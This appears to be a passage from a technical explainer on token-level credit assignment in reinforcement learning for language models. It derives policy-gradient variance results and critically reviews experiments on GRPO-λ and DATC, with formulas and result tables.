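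### Why one reward is correct on average

Let $J$ be the average return of the responses that a policy generates for a prompt, so $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, G(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, G(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

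The return of the whole response multiplies every token's gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples responses and credits each token with the full return, so it follows the correct gradient on average, whatever the token rewards are.

It may seem wrong to credit a token with rewards that came before it, but these cancel on average. At a given prefix $s$ the rewards already collected are a fixed number $c(s)$, and

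$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[c(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = c(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = c(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The expected sum of rewards from token $y_t$ onwards is its action value $Q(s_t, y_t)$, so replacing $G(y)$ with this value or with the advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for text. It concludes that PPO and GRPO can already model token-level rewards without observing any. The theorem requires the response's score to be a sum of token rewards, a condition that text always meets, as shown earlier. But the paper defines "token-level modeling" as having the correct expected gradient, and an algorithm could meet that definition even if it needed a million responses to detect one harmful word.

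The proof also doesn't quite cover GRPO, which divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation. GRPO's original form also divides each response's update by its length. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *GRPO-λ* that dividing by length favours shorter responses.

### Noise and length

The two-token example shows how much the estimates can vary around the correct average. Suppose training adjusts only the logit for choosing *a* first, starting from the uniform reference policy. The gradient of the first token's log-probability is then 0.5 if the response starts with *a* and −0.5 if it starts with *b*. Multiplying by three different kinds of credit gives these estimates from a single response:

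| Credit for the first token | *aa* | *ab* | *ba* | *bb* | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | 0.693 | 0 | −0.347 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.378 |
| Return minus the prompt's value | 0.433 | −0.260 | −0.087 | 0.260 | 0.087 | 0.274 |
| Exact advantage | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0 |

All three have the same mean. With whole returns, however, it takes 19 responses to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient itself. Subtracting the prompt's value, which GRPO estimates from its group average, reduces this to 10. With the exact advantage, one response is enough. (The noise disappears completely only because the two first tokens are equally likely.)

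Longer responses make the problem worse. When transitions are deterministic, the changes in value along a response add up:

$$G(y) - V^\pi(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\pi(s_t, y_t).$$

Giving every token the response's total therefore credits it with its own advantage plus every other token's. The advantages at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If all $T$ advantages have about the same variance, the variance of the total is about $T$ times that of one token's advantage.

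On a pass/fail task where the model succeeds half the time, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 at any response length. A typical token's advantage in a response of $T$ tokens is only about $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.022 for 500 tokens and 0.0033 for 23,000. The number of responses needed to detect that token's effect therefore grows in proportion to the length. In real responses, some tokens affect the outcome more than others, and a token that decides it is easier to detect, but GRPO still gives that token the same credit as the tokens around it.

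He and colleagues accept the argument about noise. They derive a near-optimal baseline, the expected reward at the current prefix, and point out that GRPO estimates it only at the prompt. They therefore expect PPO to outperform GRPO if it has a good value network, and their own algorithm, TRePO, to do so if it has enough samples. TRePO samples completions from selected positions, much as VinePPO does, and interpolates between those positions. A reward model that scores only complete responses may therefore be all that training needs, even if giving every token the same advantage is wasteful.

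To reduce sampling, TRePO also uses completions from later prefixes to estimate an earlier prefix's value, which breaks the unbiasedness argument. Those completions already contain the token being evaluated, so the baseline depends on that token and no longer cancels. If TRePO draws equally many completions from the prompt and from the prefix *a*, it estimates the prompt's value as 0.607 instead of the true 0.520, which halves the advantage of *a* from 0.173 to 0.087.

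### Learning from stored responses

REINFORCE needs fresh responses from the current policy. Preference pairs are usually collected once and stored, so a developer can't average out chance correlations in them by sampling more. For example, if most of the rejected responses with invented dates also happen to begin with "Certainly", that correlation is present in every pass over the data.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether stored responses with only a total reward (outcome supervision) require more data than stored responses with a reward for each step (process supervision). Their method fits a step reward $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals, by least squares, and then treats $\hat r$ as if somebody had observed it. For $n$ responses of $H$ steps each, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in any policy's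 estimated return is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi) \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures coverage, and is large if $\pi$ often makes choices that the data rarely contain. Earlier analyses used the same ratio computed over whole trajectories, and that ratio can be exponentially larger. Since process supervision also depends on $C(\pi)$, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

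This is surprising, because $\hat r$ could be far too high early in a trajectory and far too low later, and still match the total. But many trajectories pass through the same state, so each beginning occurs with many different endings. Errors before the state can then cancel errors after it only if both are nearly constant across these trajectories. Such a constant error amounts to potential-based shaping and is harmless.

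In text, however, two different beginnings never lead to the same prefix. The last prefix and token together contain the whole response, so $C(\pi)$ becomes the largest ratio of a whole response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the policy that generated the data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level DPO, and expect their tighter bound to be useful in settings such as robotics, where states recur. If $\pi$ makes every token of a 500-token response 1% more probable, the ratio is 145. At 10% per token, it is about $5 \times 10^{20}$. Process supervision has the same coefficient, so the theorem still shows no advantage for step rewards in text, but the guarantee is too weak to reveal much about how much data either kind of training needs.

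The polynomial factor could also hide a large practical difference. An error proportional to $H^{3/2}$ means the required number of responses grows with $H^3$, so treating a response as 500 tokens instead of 10 reasoning steps multiplies that number by 125,000. This is an upper bound, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether such factors can be removed. For preference pairs, the error bound also contains $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. They attribute this exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When two returns differ by 5, the worse response wins only 0.7% of comparisons, so it takes many comparisons to tell whether the gap is 5 or 6.

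### Advantages and action values as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also study step rewards estimated from rollouts. They prove that the advantage function of *any* policy $\mu$ can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. The reason is an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Maximising the summed advantages maximises $J(\pi)$, because $J(\mu)$ is a constant. For text, this is another case of potential-based shaping.

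Action values don't have this property, and Jia and colleagues prove that using them as step rewards can lead to a worse policy. When transitions are deterministic, the values of the intermediate prefixes remain in the sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^\mu(s_t, a_t) = G(y) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} V^\mu(s_t).$$

If the return of *ab* in the two-token example drops to −ln 16, the reference policy's value after *a* is −0.693. The action values of *aa* are then −0.693 and 1.386, which sum to 0.693. The action values of *ba* sum to 1.040. Training on these sums would favour *ba*, although *aa* has twice the return.

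Summed action values can also reward padding. If rollouts succeed from nearly every prefix, a correct solution of twenty steps scores about 20, while a correct solution of ten steps scores about 10. A developer who labels steps by their rollout success rate should therefore sum the differences between neighbouring steps' rates, not the rates themselves.

The result about advantages requires the estimates to be accurate at the prefixes that new policies will visit, and its bound again contains a coverage coefficient. The result also concerns only which policy is best, so a poor choice of $\mu$ can still make learning slow.

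The theoretical positions are compatible because they rest on different premises. He and colleagues assume enough fresh responses for the noise to average out. Jia and colleagues allow stored responses, but assume good coverage and compare worst-case data requirements, ignoring constant and polynomial factors. The case for token-level estimates depends on responses being limited and on the estimates removing more error than they introduce. Only experiments can show whether that second condition holds.

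### GRPO-λ

GRPO-λ tries to give GRPO a feature of PPO without the cost of a value network. PPO usually computes its advantages by generalised advantage estimation. This takes the changes in estimated value from each token to the next, $\delta_t$, and adds them up with decaying weights, $A_t = \sum_l \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$. (With $\gamma = 1$, only $\lambda$ controls the decay.) A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more heavily on the value network. Parthasarathi and colleagues rearrange the resulting update as

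$$\sum_t A_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t-1} \lambda^l\, \nabla \log \pi(y_{t-l} \mid s_{t-l}).$$

GRPO has no value network to supply $\delta_t$, so they substitute GRPO's advantage for the whole response, $A$, at every position.

That substitution changes the method a great deal. True value changes add up to the outcome minus the prompt's value, whereas here the full outcome counts again at each position. Collecting the terms for token $t$ gives it a total weight of

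$$A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}) = A\, \frac{1 - \lambda^{T-t+1}}{1 - \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$ and 256 tokens, the first token has a weight of about 92 and the last a weight of 1, before any clipping. GRPO-λ sets these weights by position alone, without measuring which tokens mattered, so a correct step and a wrong one in the same place get equal credit.

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on four sets of maths problems, with eight responses per prompt and the same number of training steps for both methods. They noticed no significant difference in running time between the two. The table shows accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks and all four training sets.

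| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

GRPO-λ's advertised gain of 4.5 points over GRPO for the 7B model comes from one training set. On two of the other training sets, the gain was 0.4 points or less. Of the 4.5 points, 2.0 come from AIME 2024, where the methods differ by three problems out of thirty. GRPO also beat all eight versions of GRPO-λ when R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B was trained on GSM8K. The results list one score per configuration, without error bars, so it is hard to tell how many of these differences would hold if the runs were repeated.

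A variant of the method multiplies the loss on token $t$ by $1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{t-1}$, which gives the last tokens the most weight, whereas the original favours the first. If the gains came from crediting the right positions, the two schemes should perform differently. But averaged over all the settings tested on the two 1.5B models, the original scored 34.5% and 34.3%, and the variant 34.6% and 34.5%.

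The gains may therefore come from something both versions share. Both make the reward term much larger relative to the KL penalty, and the trained models moved further from the reference policy than under GRPO. Both also raise any advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, so training pushes the model only weakly away from bad responses. The published settings list this limit only for GRPO-λ. The natural control would be GRPO with the same limit and a weaker KL penalty.

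### Credit from the reward model's gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use weights that depend on the content of the response. Their method, DATC, redistributes GRPO's advantage $A$ among the tokens using the reward model's gradients.

A reward model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding. One backward pass gives the gradient $f_t$ of the score with respect to the embedding at every position, which indicates how the score would change if the token there were slightly different. Let $W_b$ be the embedding of an alternative token $b$ and $p_t(b)$ its probability under the current policy. DATC estimates how much better $b$ would be than the policy's average choice as

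$$C_t(b) = f_t \cdot \Big(W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\, W_c\Big).$$

It then works out whether making the chosen token $y_t$ more probable would raise the score, taking into account that the other tokens must become less probable:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(y_t)\, C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big], \qquad w_t = T\, \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise its rewards. Each token's advantage becomes $A w_t$. In a good response, tokens with a high $d_t$ get more of the credit, and in a bad response, tokens with a low $d_t$ get more of the blame. The weights average 1. DATC standardises $d_t$ and adjusts the temperature $\tau$ to keep each weight between 1/4 and 4.

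$C_t$ resembles an advantage, but it holds the rest of the response fixed when a token changes. Deleting "not" from the middle of an argument makes the following sentences incoherent, whereas a model that had never written "not" would have continued differently. The estimate also assumes that the score changes linearly between one token and another. Because $w_t$ depends on the chosen token, the expected gradient differs from GRPO's. Besides removing noise, DATC uses information from the reward model that the score alone doesn't contain. He and colleagues point out that the gains from earlier token-reward methods could come from token-level credit or simply from such extra information.

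The comparison with GRPO is fairly well controlled. Both methods started from the same model and used the same reward model and 2,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. DATC took 5.7–9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. The "Base" models had brief supervised fine-tuning first. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and the DATC figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
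|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B Base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

The gain on Qwen3 14B Base is far larger than the variation between seeds, but the gains on the Instruct version are smaller than one standard deviation. Hu and colleagues report no spread for GRPO, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge.

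These AlpacaEval scores aren't length-controlled, but DATC's responses late in training were shorter than GRPO's for both Base models (498 tokens versus 605 for Llama), so a judge's preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the gains on those models. For Qwen3 14B Instruct, DATC's responses were longer, which makes its small gain even less certain.

Further tests on Qwen3 14B Base help show where the improvement comes from. RED, an earlier method, derives token rewards from the difference between the reward model's scores for successive prefixes. P2T, also earlier, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each token, but does not account for how the policy update would change the probabilities.

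| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, using only the size of the gradients | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The shuffled version keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens they apply to. The DPO variants with token weights lacked this control. Shuffling lowers the AlpacaEval score by 17 points, to below GRPO's. Unequal weights are therefore harmful in themselves, and DATC's benefit depends on applying them to the right tokens.

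The other rows show that finer credit can easily be worse than none. Removing the direction of the gradients left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. RED's result is more puzzling because its token rewards differ from the final score only by potential-based shaping, and that shouldn't change which policy is best. A reward model trained on complete responses may score fragments erratically, which would make these token rewards very noisy.

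Human evaluators agreed with the automatic judge. Seven people chose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 new prompts. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17%, P2T 15% and RED 3%. The checkpoints came from three training seeds.

A fairer test of efficiency would give GRPO the extra 5.7–9.1% of GPU time. That seems unlikely to close the 12-point gap on Qwen3 14B Base, though it might close the gap on the Instruct version. Each run also lasted only 250 policy updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO would catch up with more training.

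### Length, feedback and fresh data

In theory, finer estimates should help most with long responses, but these experiments barely test this. The GRPO-λ experiments limited responses to 256 tokens during training, or 768 for the largest model, and Llama's responses in the DATC experiment averaged 500–600 tokens late in training. VinePPO had a larger lead on competition problems than on school-level ones, but the competition problems are also harder. An experiment that isolates length would need tasks with different numbers of steps but similar success rates.

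The type of feedback determines which finer estimates are available. An answer checker gives no gradients, so a developer has to train a value network or sample completions, which worked for VinePPO. A reward model for open-ended text can be differentiated, and DATC shows that the reward model's gradients can improve credit assignment with little extra compute. However, DATC requires the policy and the reward model to have matching vocabularies, and it inherits the reward model's mistakes.

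All of this evidence comes from training on fresh responses, where noise averages out even without finer estimates. The argument for token-level credit is stronger for stored preference pairs, but the experiments there are less conclusive. Several DPO variants with token weights beat ordinary DPO, but also changed the effective $\beta$, the data or the treatment of length.
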